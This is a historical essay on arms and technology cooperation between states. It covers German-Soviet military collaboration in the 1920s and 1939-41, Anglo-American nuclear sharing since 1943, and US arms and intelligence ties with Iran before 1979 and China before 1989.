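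Soviet Russia had plenty of land beyond the inspectors' reach, but civil war had devastated its arms industry, and its officers were poorly trained. As late as 1924, its air force had only 173 serviceable aircraft, according to Mints's *Рец. на*, a Russian review of Johnson's book *Faustian Bargain*.

Both sides also wanted Poland gone. The new Polish state held land that had belonged to the German and Russian empires, and France supported it as a barrier against both countries. In August 1920, while the Red Army was fighting for Warsaw, Seeckt wrote secretly to his senior officers that Poland's fall would remove a key support of the Versailles treaty. Little more than a year after German soldiers had been shooting communists in Berlin, he ordered the whole officer corps to maintain a pro-Soviet attitude.

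### The leased factories

Seeckt first hoped to move arms production to Russia and draw on it in a future war. The Soviet government offered foreign firms concessions, which were contracts to lease and run a Soviet plant and share the profits with the state. Over twelve years the Red Army's negotiators worked on 255 concession or technical-aid agreements with German companies.

The most important concession was an aircraft works that the Junkers company ran at Fili, outside Moscow. The Reichswehr invested in it and in Bersol, a poison-gas works near Samara. Fili built only 150 aircraft under German management, and Junkers lost a lot of money. The Soviet government bought out both plants in 1927.

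The Germans considered the two ventures failures, but the Soviet Union benefited from them. Mints points out that 150 aircraft was a large number for an air force with 173 in working order. Fili later became the country's main producer of heavy bombers, and by 1936 Bersol was making four tonnes of mustard gas a day. The German investors could not take back the buildings or the skills of the Soviet workforce.

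The losses at Fili also led to the arrangement's first serious crisis. In December 1926 the owner of Junkers leaked details of the programme to members of the German parliament, and the *Manchester Guardian* reported on secret arms shipments from Russia. The German government, which knew little of what its army was doing, lost a vote of confidence and fell.

Cooperation paused, but Stalin and the German foreign minister, Gustav Stresemann, both approved its resumption, and it then expanded. Britain and France could have punished Germany for breaking the treaty, but at Britain's request the Allies withdrew their inspectors in January 1927, even though the inspectors had concluded in their final report that Germany had never disarmed. The arrangement therefore survived public exposure, though the consequences were much milder than either army had feared. The Reichswehr had worried that the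 Allies might occupy all of Germany.

Few Germans knew the details even after the scandal. Historians had little firm knowledge of the cooperation until Speidel (1953) described it in *Reichswehr und Rote Armee*. He had helped plan the cooperation as a staff officer and had flown in Russia himself.

### The flying school, the tank school and the gas site

In 1925, the Reichswehr leased an airfield at Lipetsk, about 500 kilometres southeast of Moscow, where it ran a flying school. Some 140 Germans worked there in an average summer and 40 in winter, alongside 340 Soviet staff. The school cost 4 million Reichsmarks in 1929, its most expensive year. It trained about 120 German fighter pilots and more than 300 ground crew. *Sowing the Wind*, an earlier article by Johnson in War on the Rocks, puts the number of Germans who lived there at nearly 1,000, including mechanics, observers and engineers.

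In return for the site, the Soviet air force got access to all the technology at Lipetsk and trained its own men there. German aircraft makers sent prototypes for testing, and Soviet engineers copied some of the designs. When they thought the Germans were sharing too little, they stole blueprints. The Germans, in turn, adopted paratroops and the dive bomber from the Soviet air force.

The Kama tank school near Kazan grew out of a December 1926 agreement and began courses in 1929. More than 200 Soviet and German students learned to drive, command and maintain tanks there. By one count, only about 30 were German specialists, which would make most of the students Soviet. The manufacturers Krupp, Daimler and Rheinmetall also sent engineers to work on new tank models.

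A Red Army report listed what Soviet designers had gained from Kama, including a Krupp suspension for the T-28 tank, welded hulls, gun sights and optical instruments for observation. Johnson argues that such borrowings helped shape the T-34, the main Soviet tank of the Second World War.

He also writes that the Germans copied the three-man turret from the T-28. With a third man in the turret, the commander could direct the crew while the other two loaded and fired the gun. Mints, however, traces the turret to German trials of experimental tanks at Kama, and says these trials also led the Germans to fit radios in all their tanks. Whichever account is right, German crews with three-man turrets and radios had a marked advantage over the French in 1940.

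The two historians also differ over how directly Kama led to Germany's wartime tanks. War on the Rocks describes engineers there testing designs that would lead to the Panzer I to IV, which made up the bulk of German tank production during the war. Mints notes that German engineers did not design the tanks and aircraft with which Germany entered the war until after 1933, and never tested them at the Soviet sites, though he agrees that these engineers relied heavily on research from Kama and Lipetsk. Germany therefore mainly gained experience and people who could pass it on. Several hundred German officers trained in the Soviet Union when the whole officer corps numbered only 4,000. Without them, Mints writes, Germany would have had too few young professional tank officers and military pilots in the early 1930s.

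The gas programme began in 1926 at Podosinki, on the edge of Moscow, where German chemists posed as employees of an agricultural company. They tested ways of spraying poison from aircraft. Some of the spraying was so inaccurate that the two armies decided to move the work further from the capital, to Tomka, in the Saratov region on the Volga.

For the Germans, the most useful result of the trials was the conclusion that gas did not suit a fast-moving war and that gas attacks on cities would cost too much for what they achieved. The Soviets used German help to expand production. By 1931 German scientists and engineers were managing about half of the Soviet chemical weapons programme.

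The Red Army also sent 156 senior officers to Germany for manoeuvres and training courses from 1924 onwards. This training mattered at least as much as the machines did, because the Red Army had so few experienced commanders.

### Why the sites closed in 1933

Adolf Hitler became chancellor in January 1933, and the Reichswehr left Lipetsk that autumn, on 12 October according to Korrell (2007), in *Albatros- und Heinkel-Flugzeuge bei der Fliegerschule der Reichswehr in Lipezk*. The timing suggests that ideology played a part in ending the cooperation, and War on the Rocks counts Hitler's antipathy towards the Soviet Union among his motives. But Johnson notes that most of the bases ran for another training season and closed once Hitler felt confident enough to train and test in Germany.

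Germany's need for secret sites had begun to shrink before Hitler took office. The inspectors had been gone for six years, and in December 1932 the powers at the Geneva disarmament talks recognized Germany's claim to equal status. Another chancellor might well have brought the pilots home too, though perhaps more slowly. But Hitler's willingness to rearm in defiance of the treaty removed much of the remaining need, so his accession and the declining value of secrecy were linked causes of the withdrawal. If he had still feared French intervention, he would have had good reason to keep using Lipetsk, whatever he thought of communism.

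The Soviet government thought the Germans were doing too little development work at Lipetsk, and it was improving its relations with the West. This probably made the closure easier to accept, but it is unlikely to have caused it. Between 1934 and 1938 Soviet envoys repeatedly offered Germany a renewed military partnership, even while Stalin was seeking allies against Hitler. These offers suggest that the Soviet government had not simply lost interest in German technology.

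Hitler refused these offers. By then he had an ideological reason to refuse and little need to accept, and the refusals alone cannot show which mattered more. His conduct in 1939 is better evidence on this question.

### Equipment for raw materials, 1939–1941

German and Soviet diplomats began new trade talks in December 1938, but these stalled because Hitler still hoped for a pact with Poland against the Soviet Union. At the end of March 1939, Britain guaranteed Poland's independence, and Poland accepted. Hitler ordered plans for an invasion three days later, and now he needed Soviet neutrality. He had his diplomats tell Moscow that relations should enter "a new Rapallo stage." He still hated communism, but the change in his plans for Poland led him back to a partner he had turned down for years.

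The pact of 23 August 1939 divided eastern Europe between the two states, and in September they invaded Poland from either side. They then agreed on a much larger exchange than in the 1920s. Germany promised machine tools, weapons, other industrial goods and entire warships. In return Stalin promised 800,000 tons of iron and roughly a million tons each of grain and oil, together with chrome, copper, nickel, tin and other materials that the German war industry needed. The warships would take much longer to deliver than the grain.

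Military help also resumed. German officers went back to the Soviet Union to advise on training and technology. Germany agreed to resupply Soviet submarines in the war against Finland, and the Soviet Union did the same for German ships raiding British trade. In November 1939 the German navy opened a base on Soviet soil near Murmansk.

The partnership began to break down after France fell in June 1940. Johnson explains this by saying that Germany's victory had destroyed most of the international order that both sides opposed, and with it their main reason to cooperate. In November, Hitler tried to base the alliance on the continuing war with Britain instead. He invited the Soviet foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, to Berlin and proposed that the Soviet Union join the war. Hitler found Molotov's terms too high, and a month later he ordered preparations for an invasion of the Soviet Union.

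Johnson gives ideology too little weight here. Losing a common enemy explains why two partners might stop helping each other, but not why one would attack the other with three million men. Hitler's hatred of communism had not prevented the pact, but it may have made an invasion more attractive than a cold peace once France no longer threatened him in the west. The evidence for this is indirect, since Hitler and Stalin also had competing aims in eastern Europe that rulers of any ideology might have fought over.

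### What each side had by June 1941

Germany had gained the time and space to train a generation of officers while its army was supposed to have no tanks or aircraft. It had then received Soviet raw materials while the war cut it off from much of world trade. The oil and grain already delivered would not last long. By invading, Hitler gave up further Soviet supplies, expecting to take what he needed by force.

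The Soviet gains were more durable because they were largely factories, tools and the skills of the people who used them. Soviet tank production rose from 26 in 1928 to 3,121 in 1932. Johnson calculates that by the eve of the war, plants that German firms had built, managed or equipped produced most Soviet tanks and chemical weapons and a substantial share of aircraft. Mints cautions that the Soviet Union bought much of this machinery through ordinary trade, outside any secret military arrangement. If so, the joint sites deserve less credit, but the Soviet Union still gained the factories.

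Each partner used what it had learned against the other. German tank officers and pilots with experience at the Soviet sites had trained the invasion forces, which met Soviet tanks whose designers had learned from Krupp. Cooperation had also not taught the two sides to judge each other well. According to Mints, German officers came home from the Soviet Union with contempt for the country and its army, which contributed to a catastrophic underestimate of Soviet defences in 1941. He adds that the earlier contacts with Germany indirectly helped provoke Stalin's purge of the Red Army in 1937 and 1938, which cost the Soviet Union some of the military strength it had gained.

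Britain and France, by comparison, were both democracies and had fought the last war as allies, yet in 1938 the British navy still withheld basic technical information about the German fleet from the French because its leaders thought sharing it would break faith with an Anglo-German naval agreement. According to Johnson, the difference arose because the German and Soviet armies consistently agreed on who their enemy was, while London worried about its empire and Paris about the Rhine. Public opinion also mattered, since British and French governments answered to voters who strongly favoured disarmament, whereas the Reichswehr concealed much of its work even from its own ministers.

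The German–Soviet exchange continued partly because both countries opposed Poland and the western powers, and partly because, in the 1920s, each army controlled something the other badly needed and could hardly get elsewhere. Neither could stop sharing without losing what it received. China had no comparable leverage over Moscow in 1959. But the balance lasted only as long as the needs did, and Germany needed Soviet airfields much less once it could rearm at home. The two countries armed each other without ever settling how either would be safe from the other afterwards.

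## American–British nuclear cooperation since 1943

The United States and Britain built the atomic bomb together during the Second World War, stopped sharing nuclear secrets in 1946 and began again in earnest in 1958. Both were democracies throughout, and neither came to regard the other as an enemy.

Britain initially led the United States in work on an atomic bomb. In 1941 a British committee concluded that a bomb was feasible, perhaps within two years. That October President Franklin Roosevelt suggested to the prime minister, Winston Churchill, that the two countries coordinate their efforts or even run them jointly. Churchill took until December to reply, and the programmes stayed separate. American spending then rose sharply, and by 1943 Britain needed to join the American project.

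### The wartime promises

Roosevelt and Churchill set the terms of cooperation in the *Quebec Agreement*, which they signed on 19 August 1943. The two countries promised never to use the bomb against each other, and to get each other's consent before using it against anyone else or telling third parties about it. A Combined Policy Committee of three Americans, two Britons and a Canadian would oversee the work from Washington.

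The committee's members and their immediate technical advisers could exchange everything, and scientists could exchange ideas freely with colleagues working on the same part of the project. But the committee had to approve each exchange about the design, construction and operation of large plants, based on whether it would help finish the project as early as possible. Sharing information for a British plant to be built after the war could hardly meet that criterion. The only clause about the post-war years concerned industry and commerce, and in it Churchill gave up any claim beyond what the American president considered fair.

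A year later, at Roosevelt's home in Hyde Park, New York, the two leaders went further in *The Roosevelt-Churchill "Tube Alloys" Deal* (1944), named after the British code word for the bomb project. They agreed to continue "full collaboration" for military and commercial purposes after Japan's defeat until both governments chose to end it. The memorandum did not define full collaboration, so the two governments could later disagree about what they owed each other while each claimed to be honouring the agreement.

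Neither legislature approved these documents, and few officials knew of the second. Among Roosevelt's advisers, only Harry Hopkins and Admiral William Leahy had heard of it, and Leahy's memory of it was muddled. Roosevelt died in April 1945. When a British representative raised the memorandum that June, the Americans could not find their copy, so London sent a photocopy. The American copy turned up many years later among the papers of Roosevelt's naval aide. Someone had apparently filed it there thinking that tube alloys had to do with ships' guns or boilers. Britain published the Quebec text only in 1954, according to the treaty record in UK Parliament's *Articles of agreement governing collaboration* (1943).

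The arrangement worked while the war lasted. British scientists joined Los Alamos, where four of them led groups, and in July 1945 Britain consented to the use of the bomb against Japan.

### How the exchange closed

By the autumn of 1945 both signatories had left office. Their successors, Harry Truman and Clement Attlee, signed a new memorandum with Canada's prime minister, Mackenzie King, on 16 November, promising "full and effective cooperation in the field of atomic energy." They left the details to the Combined Policy Committee.

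The talks there soon broke down, as the State Department official R. Gordon Arneson later recounted in *Background Information re United States-United Kingdom Atomic Energy Relations*. The first American draft provided for a full exchange. Then the American members pointed out that they might have to register a new agreement with the United Nations, where its publication could damage the talks on international control of atomic energy. Britain meanwhile announced that it would build large reactors to make plutonium. The Americans doubted whether they should help with such plants in a country so exposed to attack in a future war.

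Attlee argued that Britain had given up its own atomic projects at home during the war and had earned the information it now needed. He also complained that the United States cooperated readily over uranium, which benefited it, but far less on matters that would benefit Britain. Truman replied that the promise covered only basic science, and that nobody had told him otherwise when he signed. A longer memorandum signed by officials of both countries at the time gives his reading some support, since it promised full cooperation only in basic research. Attlee then asked King to take his side, but King declined. In a U.S. State Department document (1946), Under Secretary Dean Acheson described Canada's reply as a way to avoid interpreting the text at all.

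On 1 August 1946 Truman signed the Atomic Energy Act, also called the McMahon Act. It created a category of secret "restricted data" that officials could not share with any foreign government, including an ally's. When it took effect in January 1947, British scientists still working in the United States lost access to papers they had written days before.

Congress passed the Act without knowing about the Hyde Park memorandum. Its Joint Committee on Atomic Energy learned of the Quebec Agreement only in May 1947, and members were furious that Britain held a veto over the American bomb. Even the cabinet was unsure of its obligations. The U.S. State Department's *Minutes of a Meeting of the Secretaries of State, War, and Navy* (1947) record the navy secretary, James Forrestal, asking in September whether the "alleged Churchill-Roosevelt agreement" was still binding. A State Department official,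 Edmund Gullion, answered that the government admitted the wartime agreements were valid but had never decided whether they still applied.

This secrecy may not have caused the break. If the wartime promises had been public, Congress might have written an exception for Britain into the Act, but the reaction in May 1947 suggests that it might equally have demanded an end to the promises.

The break began before the Act. Truman refused to share plant designs in April 1946, more than three months before he signed it, and Gullion conceded that the exchange had been "largely held up on our decision." The Act mattered more afterwards, because a president who could have reversed his own refusal in a week now needed Congress to change the law.

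The discovery of Soviet espionage hardened opinion in the same months. Igor Gouzenko, a Soviet cipher clerk in Ottawa, had defected in September 1945, and his evidence led to the conviction of Alan Nunn May, a British physicist who had worked on the joint project in Montreal. After that, American officials could hardly defend sending Britain more secrets.

### Trading uranium for information

Britain still had uranium. From July 1946 the two countries divided new ore equally, which gave Britain far more than it could use while the American programme ran short. By late 1947 the British stockpile had reached about 3,200 tons.

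The deadlock in the United Nations negotiations gave Washington another reason to reopen talks. In August 1947, State Department planners under George Kennan advised a return to close relations with Britain and Canada, according to *Atomic Shield*, Hewlett and Duncan's official history of the US Atomic Energy Commission. This time officials consulted Congress first. In a telegram that December, the State Department reported that the Joint Committee, including its leading Republicans, had reviewed the American aims and responded sympathetically.

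The United States, Britain and Canada reached an informal arrangement, or *modus vivendi*, on 7 January 1948. It ended Britain's veto over the use of the bomb and gave the United States all the ore from the Belgian Congo for two years, along with much of the British stockpile. In return, the United States agreed to exchange information with Britain in nine areas. Robert Lovett, Acheson's successor, told the Joint Committee that the exchange was "heavily loaded in our favor." According to Lovett's *Statement by the Under Secretary of State* (1948), the British delegates had arrived with orders not to ship a single pound of uranium. They gave way after the Americans argued that no Western country would be safe if American bomb production slowed.

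Britain had thus given up its strongest bargaining leverage for an exchange that the 1946 Act still restricted. Arneson acknowledged that the United States shared less in practice than Britain wanted, and attributed this to the Act.

In 1949 the Truman administration wanted to share more with Britain but met strong resistance. The U.S. State Department's *Record of the Meeting of the Joint Congressional Committee on Atomic Energy* (1949) shows that on 27 July the Republican senator Bourke Hickenlooper called any proposal to give away American secrets "offensive." His colleague Eugene Millikin thought the United States had all the leverage and could make the British do whatever it wanted. Millikin's view helps explain why the exchange stayed so limited, since he saw little to gain from a partner with nothing left to withhold. In a poll that September, 72 per cent of Americans opposed sharing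 atomic secrets with England.

American and British officials negotiated through the autumn after the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949. In early 1950 Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who had come to Los Alamos with the British team, confessed to spying for Moscow. Hewlett and Duncan title their account of the end of the talks "Fuchs and failure." Withholding new information from Britain could not undo Fuchs's leaks, but the affair confirmed American fears about British security, which could divide the two democracies even if they trusted each other's intentions.

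### What independent capability changed

A British cabinet sub-committee decided in January 1947 to build a bomb without American help. Ministers feared that the United States would withdraw from Europe, wanted Britain to remain a great power and had just seen the wartime exchange of nuclear information end. Veterans of Los Alamos supplied much of the knowledge the project needed, but there were gaps, especially in working plutonium metal. On 3 October 1952 Britain exploded its first nuclear device off the coast of Western Australia, with a force of about 25,000 tons of TNT.

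British officials hoped that this success would persuade Washington to share again. But a month later the United States tested a thermonuclear device, or hydrogen bomb, and Britain was again years behind. The cabinet approved a British hydrogen bomb in July 1954. In 1956 Britain still had only fourteen atomic bombs.

Congress loosened the law slightly in 1954 but watched closely how President Dwight Eisenhower used it. In July 1956, after a unanimous vote, the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy (1956) wrote to him that it was "seriously disturbed" by his attorney general's broad reading of the new Act.

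Fifteen months later, on 4 October 1957, the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. The launch suggested that Soviet rockets could carry a warhead to the United States, and American leaders could no longer assume a comfortable technical lead. Later that month Eisenhower promised Harold Macmillan, the British prime minister, that he would ask Congress to change the law. Britain carried out its first fully successful hydrogen bomb test in November and tested an improved design the following April. Congress amended the Act in the summer of 1958, and the two governments signed the Mutual Defence Agreement on 3 July.

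Eisenhower made his promise before the November test, so the British hydrogen bomb cannot have prompted it. Sputnik better explains the timing. British capability probably had more influence on what Congress would accept. The amended law allowed Americans to share weapon designs only with an ally that had already made substantial progress on its own weapons, and Britain was the only one that had. Once Britain could build a hydrogen bomb, American secrecy mainly forced an ally to spend money repeating American work and denied the Americans a second group of designers to learn from.

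Neither condition had been enough earlier. The Soviet test of 1949 increased the threat, but Britain did not yet have a bomb. When Britain tested one in 1952, the Fuchs case was still recent and the Americans were about to move far ahead. The Soviet Union had no comparable reason to resume its nuclear exchange with China after the Chinese test of 1964, because by then it considered China a danger.

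### The agreement of 1958

The Mutual Defence Agreement lets the two countries exchange nuclear material (such as enriched uranium), submarine reactor technology, the non-nuclear parts of weapons, and information about nuclear weapons. It forbids the transfer of complete weapons. Each country therefore builds and owns its warheads, although the British ones may draw on American designs and parts.

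Much of the exchange is between scientists from Aldermaston, the main site of Britain's Atomic Weapons Establishment, and their colleagues from the American weapons laboratories, who meet in joint working groups. Because few people are qualified to do this work, each side values a second team that can check its reasoning. Britain also held 24 underground tests at the American site in Nevada between 1962 and 1991.

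Most of the US–UK Mutual Defense Agreement had no end date, but the governments had to extend Article III bis, on transfers of material and equipment, every five or ten years. The 2014 extension changed "2014" to "2024" throughout the article (UK government, 2015). On 25 July 2024 the governments removed the end date by deleting the words "prior to December 31, 2024" (UK government, 2024). *The United States and the United Kingdom amend the Mutual Defense Agreement* (2024), from the International Panel on Fissile Materials, a group of independent experts, identifies this as the key change.

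The amendment also allows Britain to send naval reactor technology to the United States, whereas previously Britain could only receive it. The Ministry of Defence's *Explanatory Memorandum on the Amendment to the Agreement* lists two further changes that would matter if the governments disagreed seriously. The amendment updates the wording on how each side must protect the other's information if the agreement ends, and it provides for the governments to settle disputes by consulting each other, without an outside tribunal.

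The change passed with little political opposition. According to the Arms Control Association's *UK, U.S. Seek Indefinite Extension of Nuclear Cooperation Pact*, senators from both American parties sponsored the extension, while seven British members of parliament sought a debate because they believed it violated the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The British government denies this on the grounds that no complete weapons change hands.

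Members of the House of Lords worried more about losing their regular chance to examine the agreement. Joe Pitt-Rashid, a Ministry of Defence official, told them that the amendments removed only "a procedural opportunity," but under questioning he withdrew his description of them as housekeeping. The exchange appears in the International Agreements Committee's *Amendments to the UK-US mutual defence agreement* (2024). With no expiry date, the transfers can no longer lapse because a government is distracted or a legislature is deadlocked. But in 1946 very few lawmakers knew there was an agreement to defend, and lawmakers will now have fewer occasions to commit themselves to the current one.

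### Britain's continuing dependence

Pitt-Rashid agreed that Britain receives more material and goods than it sends, and that the net effect is an American subsidy, though he could not put a figure on the savings. He also conceded that without American help the British deterrent would probably cost more and parts of it would be more complex.

The prime minister alone decides whether to fire British nuclear weapons, so Washington has no veto over their use, though Britain once had one over the use of American weapons. Washington's influence comes from supplying Britain's submarine-launched missiles, which it has sold to Britain since the Polaris Sales Agreement of 1963, and technology for Britain's next submarines. If Washington stopped cooperating, Britain would still have its warheads, its designs and about 7,000 staff at Aldermaston, but it would have to replace American parts and services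 at great expense. How long the force could keep operating without them is not public.

Britain learned the risk of relying on American weapons in 1962, when the United States cancelled Skybolt, an air-launched missile that the Royal Air Force was counting on. The Americans had decided they no longer needed it. At an emergency meeting with President John F. Kennedy, Prime Minister Harold Macmillan obtained the submarine-launched Polaris missile instead. The relationship survived only because Kennedy was willing to offer a substitute.

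Lord Boateng, a member of the committee, asked what would happen under an American president who was unwilling to keep subsidizing Britain. Pitt-Rashid answered that this would be a matter for future negotiation. Washington has its own reasons to continue. One speaker in a Lords debate, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *UK-US Co-operation on Using Atomic Energy for Mutual Defence* (2024), cited President Joe Biden's finding that helping Britain maintain a credible deterrent served American interests. Ending the agreement would also disrupt AUKUS, the American and British plan to supply Australia with nuclear-powered submarines. Under that plan, Australia, though a close ally, will receive much less than the United States and Britain give each other. Its reactors will come as sealed units, with no access to the fuel inside.

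### Shared values or good design?

Shared democratic values are the most familiar explanation for the agreement's long life, but they are not sufficient, because the two countries also shared them in 1946, when the United States ended the exchange. Attlee's socialist government does not seem to explain the break, although Haas counts the choice between capitalism and socialism among ideological differences. The American records of 1947 to 1949 are mostly about uranium, secrecy and the law, and contain nothing about Labour's economic policy. Churchill's return to office in 1951 also did not restore the exchange.

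Shared values may have mattered more in restoring nuclear cooperation than in preventing its breakdown. While Congress withheld nuclear secrets, Britain kept supplying uranium and the Combined Policy Committee kept meeting, so the two governments still had a relationship to build on. China and the Soviet Union had no such cooperation left after 1960. But Britain and America also had a common enemy in the Soviet Union, which would have given them reason to stay on good terms whatever their values. They kept extending the 1958 Mutual Defence Agreement after the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, so the Soviet threat cannot fully explain why it lasted.

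France is a harder test of the argument from values. It is a democracy and an American ally that built its own bomb, yet Pitt-Rashid told the Lords that its nuclear cooperation with Washington is much shallower than Britain's. Democratic values and proven capability have not been enough to produce a comparable agreement.

The institutional explanation is more convincing, but a joint committee was not enough. The wartime partners already had one, and it survived the whole rupture without restoring the exchange. The improvement in 1958 was legal. Congress had changed the law before the governments signed, and the agreement specified which kinds of information and material could pass between them. In 1946 Truman and Attlee had been arguing over a few words in a memorandum, but after the 1958 agreement an official who shared a design was carrying out American law.

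Congress gave that legal backing only after Sputnik and years of British weapons work had made sharing attractive, so the design alone does not explain the cooperation. The legal backing has since helped the cooperation survive changes of government in both countries and the end of the Cold War. However, no American president has yet tried to end the cooperation, and if one did, the British government could only ask for consultations.

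## American arms and technology in Iran before 1979 and in China before 1989

The United States has never cut off the parts and services on which Britain's nuclear forces rely, but it did cut off Iran after the 1979 revolution. It also suspended arms programmes with China after the Chinese army killed hundreds, perhaps thousands, of protesters in Beijing in June 1989. When it was cut off, Iran had nearly all the fighter aircraft it had ordered. China was still waiting for most of its equipment when its programmes were suspended, so the United States could withhold far more from China.

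### The F-14s that Iran bought

Grumman built the F-14 Tomcat for the US Navy, which needed a fighter to protect its aircraft carriers from Soviet bombers. The F-14's main weapon was the Phoenix, a missile that could destroy an aircraft about 100 miles away. Iran's ruler, Shah Mohammad Reza Pahlavi, wanted both because Soviet MiG-25s kept flying over his country. According to The Space Review, Iran ordered 30 F-14s and 424 Phoenix missiles in January 1974. Iran later raised the order to 80 aircraft and 714 missiles, with ten years of spare parts and replacement engines.

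The deal cost about $2 billion. Iran received 79 of the 80 F-14s between January 1976 and 1978, and the US Navy eventually took the last one for a test squadron, according to Trench Art's *Iran Worked Hard to Keep Its F-14s*. The number of missiles is less certain. Smithsonian Magazine's *Persian Cats* reports that 284 were delivered by late 1978, including ten for training. Trench Art gives 284 as the number ordered, which may confuse orders with deliveries, and Task & Purpose puts the order at 633. If The Space Review's figure for the order is correct, Iran had received about two-fifths of its missiles by the revolution.

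Iran could not have used the aircraft without American help. At first only the US Navy had pilots qualified to fly them, and its crews went through six months of security checks before they could take part in the transfer. Americans trained Iranian pilots, radar officers and mechanics in the United States and Iran, and American contractors helped maintain the aircraft in Iran.

In August 1977 Iranian crews used their training to shoot down a target drone flying at 50,000 feet, and the Soviet overflights soon stopped. By the time the Shah fell, Iran had pilots and mechanics who knew the aircraft well, and the United States could not take that knowledge back.

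### How Iran kept them flying

Some of those people left, including 27 F-14 pilots who, Smithsonian Magazine reports, fled the country in 1979. In March of that year the new government's prime minister, Mehdi Bazargan, suggested selling the aircraft because they were too complex for the Islamic republic to operate. Iranian and American officials discussed a sale back to the United States for the rest of the year, without much urgency, and others proposed Saudi Arabia as a buyer. Trench Art's *The Saudi F-14* describes the White House's concern about what would happen to the aircraft, which were among the most capable fighters in the world. None of these sales took place, and Washington had no other peaceful way to recover the aircraft.

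Iran's new government itself cancelled the rest of the Phoenix order and other contracts for Western arms. Relations worsened, especially after militants seized the American embassy in Tehran that November, and President Jimmy Carter imposed an arms embargo. Iran lost the help of American contractors and its normal supply of parts less than a year before Iraq invaded in September 1980.

Iranian mechanics kept some F-14s flying by stripping parts from others and improvising repairs. They also brought stored aircraft back into use, including the last F-14 Iran received, which had gone straight into storage but rejoined its squadron in September 1980. That aircraft may have become Iran's most successful F-14, according to *A Brief Overview of the F-14A Tomcat in Iranian Service*.

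Iran claims that its F-14s shot down at least 160 Iraqi aircraft during the eight-year war. The historian Tom Cooper has confirmed only 55, but even that is a good result for a fleet that lost 16 aircraft, seven of them in accidents. Iraqi pilots also learned to avoid the F-14s. A single one could be enough to make an Iraqi formation turn back, so a few working aircraft gave Iran considerable protection.

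Iran still wanted American supplies. In 1985 and 1986, officials in President Ronald Reagan's administration secretly sold it anti-tank missiles and parts for its American-made Hawk anti-aircraft missiles, hoping that Iran would get American hostages in Lebanon released. The captors freed a few hostages, but militants soon took others. Washington's control over parts had got Iran to negotiate, but the United States gained little from the negotiations.

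Nearly nine years into the embargo, American forces also still worried that an Iranian F-14 might attack them. On 3 July 1988 the crew of the US cruiser *Vincennes* mistook an Iranian airliner for an F-14 and shot it down, killing 290 people.

After the US Navy retired its own F-14s in 2006, Congress banned the sale of their parts to keep them from Iran. SlashGear's *The History Behind Iran's F-14 Tomcat Fleet* traces the ban to the Shah's purchase of the jets. More than four decades of embargo weakened Iran's fleet but did not ground it completely. Some of its F-14s were still in service in 2022, although a shortage of parts left few of them ready for combat. 19FortyFive judges that recent air strikes on Iran have very likely ended the fleet's service.

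### From Iran to the listening posts in China

The United States also lost two listening posts in northern Iran because of the revolution. It had used them to monitor Soviet missile tests, partly to check that the Soviet Union was keeping to arms control agreements. Western China had good alternative sites because it was close to the Soviet test ranges, and Americans had first proposed using it in 1975.

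The Chinese and American governments disagreed about nearly every political principle, but both regarded the Soviet Union as their main enemy. They had been sharing secrets since 1972, when President Richard Nixon's adviser Henry Kissinger briefed a Chinese general on Soviet forces, including the explosive power of individual warheads. NPR Illinois' *Shared secrets* (2022) describes that meeting and much of what is known about the listening posts, code-named Chestnut.

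China's leader, Deng Xiaoping, would not commit until the United States formally recognized his government in January 1979. He visited Washington a few weeks later. On his last night there, according to NPR Illinois, he went secretly to the headquarters of the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) and agreed with its director, Stansfield Turner, to build the stations. The CIA wanted confirmation before it sent any equipment. Deng confirmed the agreement to a group of visiting senators that April, after one of them, Joe Biden, asked whether he would go ahead. U.S. News & World Report's *Spying on Russia, with China's Help* (1981) treats the April meeting as the origin of the project, probably because Deng's visit to the CIA was still secret.

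American transport aircraft then flew the equipment to Beijing. About two dozen technicians from the National Security Agency, which intercepts foreign communications, settled there to teach the Chinese to use the computers, transmitters and radar. *CHESTNUT Program in PRC* (Gutman, 2021), a records request to the CIA, places the two stations at Korla and Qitai, in the Xinjiang region.

Chinese technicians ran the stations day to day. Time reported in 1981 that Americans had installed the equipment but came only occasionally, to check on maintenance and presumably to collect data. Both countries used the results, which covered new Soviet missiles, including their accuracy and number of warheads. The stations also picked up Soviet military communications across the border.

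China gained equipment and training it had never had access to, while the United States regained the ability to monitor Soviet tests that it had lost in Iran. Each government could cut the other off, since Beijing could withhold the recordings and Washington could stop maintaining the equipment or refuse to replace it.

### Peace Pearl

The United States also began selling weapons to China. Secretary of State Alexander Haig announced the change of policy in Beijing in June 1981, and the Reagan administration later supplied military helicopters, radar and torpedoes, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Military ties that don't bind*. Defence Secretary Caspar Weinberger proposed the largest programme, Peace Pearl, during a visit in 1983. It would fit American electronics to the J-8II, a Chinese interceptor that American officials called the F-8.

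China wanted a better interceptor because it was falling behind Soviet air power. According to a CIA assessment, it was also developing a second version of the J-8II with Chinese-made radar, missiles and engines. China therefore had an alternative from the start if the United States failed to deliver.

China signed the purchase agreement on 30 October 1986. Each aircraft would get a new radar for aiming its weapons, a navigation system, computers and a display that projects flight data in front of the pilot. Sources disagree on whether the deal covered 50 aircraft or 55. *Shengyang J-8II Peace Pearl* gives China's request as 50 complete sets and five spare kits, which probably explains the difference.

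The whole programme was worth about $550 million. In August 1987 the US Air Force gave the main contract to Grumman, the maker of Iran's F-14s, for a reported $502 million, according to The War Zone's *The U.S. Once Helped China Develop a Modern Jet Fighter*.

Grumman soon ran into trouble because its engineers lacked technical data on the J-8II and the Chinese kept changing the design, as *Peace Pearl Program* describes. In January 1989 the Air Force arranged to bring two of the fighters to the United States. Although China was receiving American technology, it also had to share information, because Grumman could not do its job properly with the little the Chinese provided.

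### What Washington suspended in June 1989

Officials met at the State Department as news of the killings reached Washington on 3 June. They agreed on suspending military cooperation and high-level visits, but nobody supported ending China's normal trading terms, according to Brookings' *June 4, 1989*. On 5 June President George H. W. Bush froze military sales to China.

His officials said the freeze covered $600 million in arms. About $500 million was for Peace Pearl, and the rest was for radar, torpedoes and improvements to Chinese artillery, some of which the United States had already shipped. The freeze stopped only the final delivery of equipment, and the first Peace Pearl shipment was not due until 1992, so development could continue on schedule. Grumman kept its 250 employees at work.

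The freeze had a more immediate effect on people. The Los Angeles Times' *China Officers Again Work in U.S. on Arms* reports that Grumman told 40 Chinese nationals working beside its staff that 5 June was their last day, and that 35 of them went home over the summer. If this was a punishment, the Pentagon had trouble keeping it up, because the Americans needed Chinese engineers to finish the work.

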